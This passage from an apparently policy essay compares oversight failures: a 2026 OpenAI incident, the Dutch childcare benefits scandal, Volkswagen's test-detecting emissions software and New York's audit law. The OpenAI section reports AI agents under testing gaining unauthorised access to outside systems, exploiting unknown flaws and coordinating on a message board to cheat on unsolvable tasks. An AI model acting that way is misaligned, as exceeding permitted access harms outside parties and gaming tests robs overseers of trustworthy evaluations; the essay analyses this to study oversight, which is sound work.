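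Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist examined the July attack as outside investigators. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment from it and read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. The agreed scope ran from 26 June to 13 July and excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. The investigators could therefore explain what the agents did, but not why OpenAI had failed to act on the signs in May.

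**Insiders** at OpenAI noticed the agents' activity in late May but did not get its significance across to the leaders handling the July outage. OpenAI's account gives no sign that anyone kept quiet out of fear. If that is correct, the company mainly needed a rule on who must hear about such a discovery and who can stop a test. OpenAI says it is now making those rules clearer. The New York Times report that the company ignored staff concerns suggests a different failure, in which managers heard a warning and did nothing. Protection from dismissal would not have fixed either problem by itself, though it might have encouraged someone to report the problem to the state.

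**A penalty** would have helped only if it had influenced the decision to run the tests without monitoring. The attack has already delayed OpenAI's work. The company paused some training, and in August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had good reason to avoid such delays, so it probably underestimated the danger. A larger fine would correct that only if it made managers look harder for risks they had missed.

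#### What the authorities did

The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states had jointly demanded an explanation from OpenAI. In October, Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* noted reports that a Federal Trade Commission investigation into OpenAI and other developers was widening.

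California sued OpenAI in November. Its lawyers complain that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). They also want OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices they consider unlawful (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that it had been open about the attack and that the state had singled it out for a problem every major AI developer has found. In August, OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

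#### Other explanations

The design of the tests also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. When agents had no honest way to succeed, they kept looking for ways to cheat. They also exploited flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's makers knew about, and an auditor might have missed these too.

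Anthropic and Meta have also reported agents gaining unauthorised access to outside systems. These reports weaken any explanation that depends only on OpenAI's culture. They don't show whether mandatory audits or broader reporting rules would have helped, because no American developer was yet subject to either.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays working parents a benefit towards childcare and checks afterwards whether they were entitled to it. For years it applied an all-or-nothing rule. Parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the cost often had to repay the whole year's benefit. A family that received €10,000 and had paid 95 per cent of its share could owe all €10,000. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, and many fell deep into debt.

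The country had nearly every tool of oversight. Parents could appeal to the courts or complain to the National Ombudsman. The tax authority employed lawyers, parliament could question ministers, and a data protection authority could impose fines. In 2014 the tax authority stopped payments to hundreds of families because it suspected their childminding agency of fraud. The warnings about that case took years to have much effect:

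- In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that it had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Managers set the advice aside, and parliament did not receive the memo until October 2020.
- In August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the harsh treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation.
- In October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, abandoned its support for the all-or-nothing rule and allowed repayments in proportion to the error.
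- In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*. It found that officials, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts had all played a part, and that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned the following month.

The missing tool was an oversight body required to respond to warnings. Palmen had found the problem and reported it in an internal memo, but managers could ignore it. The Ombudsman could recommend compensation but not order it. The courts could have ordered a remedy, but for years they accepted the tax authority's reading of the law. A second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind to People and the Law* (2024), again found failures in all three branches of the state.

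#### The algorithm and the law

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to score benefit applications for the risk of error, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. Until 2018 one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that officials were not told why the model had chosen a case, which made it hard to correct its mistakes.

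The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in July 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that the tax authority had used nationality when searching for organised fraud, and that in 2018 it still held records of 1.4 million people's dual nationality that it should have deleted years earlier. The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021. In April 2022 it fined the tax authority another €3.7 million over a separate list of about 270,000 suspected fraudsters.

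The algorithm affected which families were checked, and the all-or-nothing rule determined how much they had to repay for a mistake. With a fair model and the same rule, different families might have been ruined. If repayments had been proportionate, the family in the example would still have faced unfair scrutiny because of the biased model, but would have owed about €500. The model played no part in choosing the families in the 2014 case, whom officials targeted because of the agency they used.

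The fines could do little about the harsh repayments, because the Data Protection Authority had power over the use of personal data but not over benefit law. Its first fine also came almost a year after the government resigned. A fine on a public body moves money from one part of the state to another, so taxpayers bear the cost.

Political pressure is another explanation for the delay. After benefit fraud by a Bulgarian gang became a national scandal in 2013, politicians demanded tougher enforcement. A stronger auditor or data regulator might have faced the same resistance from ministers and members of parliament who wanted strict recovery of benefits.

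### How the tools caught Volkswagen

Volkswagen's diesel fraud is a useful comparison for AI because it also involved software that behaved better during a test. From the 2009 model year, the company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected laboratory tests. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and weakened them on the road. Volkswagen gave its own test results to the regulators, who approved the cars for years.

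In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements from three diesel cars driven on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, had commissioned the work. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit for nitrogen oxides, but one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. The researchers showed that something was wrong without access to Volkswagen's software or records.

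California's Air Resources Board could force Volkswagen to explain itself, which the researchers could not do. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars for a software update in December 2014. The board had its own laboratory, so it tested repaired cars and found that they still polluted too much. In the summer of 2015, California and federal regulators refused to approve Volkswagen's new diesel models until the company explained the results.

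In August, a Volkswagen employee told a Californian official about the cheating, against the company's instructions. Volkswagen formally admitted it on 3 September. The next year it agreed to a settlement of up to $14.7 billion to buy back or fix cars, compensate owners and fund environmental programmes. In 2017 it agreed to pay another $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties and accept an independent monitor. Two employees went to prison in the United States.

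Each tool made the next one more effective. The legal limit gave the researchers a standard, and the regulators used the researchers' readings to decide where to look. The power to withhold approval put pressure on the company before any court had ruled, and the insider supplied an explanation that nobody could have worked out from exhaust readings.

Europe had some of the same tools but got a different result. The European Commission's own research centre reported in 2011 that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. A European Parliament inquiry concluded in 2017 that the Commission and national governments had failed to act properly on such evidence. The national authorities that approved the cars had little incentive to challenge domestic manufacturers. This suggests American regulators' willingness to use their powers mattered, though American limits on nitrogen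 oxides were also stricter, which made violations easier to prove.

Luck also helped, because the university researchers were not looking for cheating. The tools took about six years to stop the fraud, so they successfully discovered and corrected it but did not prevent it. Without an agreed measure of a model's danger, AI regulators would find this success harder to repeat.

### What the cases can prove

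The table compares an early warning in each case with the first response that made, or promised, a real difference.

| Case | Early warning | Response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | *Null Compliance*, June 2024 | The department agrees to reforms, December 2025 | 18 months |
| Hugging Face | An OpenAI team notices unauthorised activity, late May 2026 | OpenAI starts stopping the tests, 19 July 2026 | About 8 weeks |
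| Dutch benefits | Palmen's memo, March 2017 | The Council of State changes course, October 2019 | 31 months |
| Volkswagen | Road tests, May 2014 | The company admits cheating, September 2015 | 16 months |

The gaps can't be used to rank the systems, because the warnings differed in strength and eight weeks is a long time when agents can break into another company in a weekend. But in every case, somebody had useful information well before the response. In the Volkswagen case, the information reached a regulator that could check it independently and withhold something the company needed.

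The Dutch case shows that a correct internal warning is not always enough, even in a country with independent courts and a data protection authority. New York's experience shows that a city can require audits and threaten fines, yet still be unable to tell who is complying.

Three failures can't show how often a missing tool leads to harm. They became well known because something went wrong, while organisations with the same gaps and no scandal attract little attention. Several things were usually wrong at once, so the cases also can't show that adding one tool would have prevented the harm. The Volkswagen case was chosen because it ended well, so it can't be used to estimate a success rate.

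New York could soon provide a better test if the department carries out its promised reforms while the law stays the same. Researchers could then survey the same 391 employers again. A large rise in published audits from the original 18 would be good evidence that enforcement had been the missing tool, especially if employers in cities without such a law showed no similar rise.
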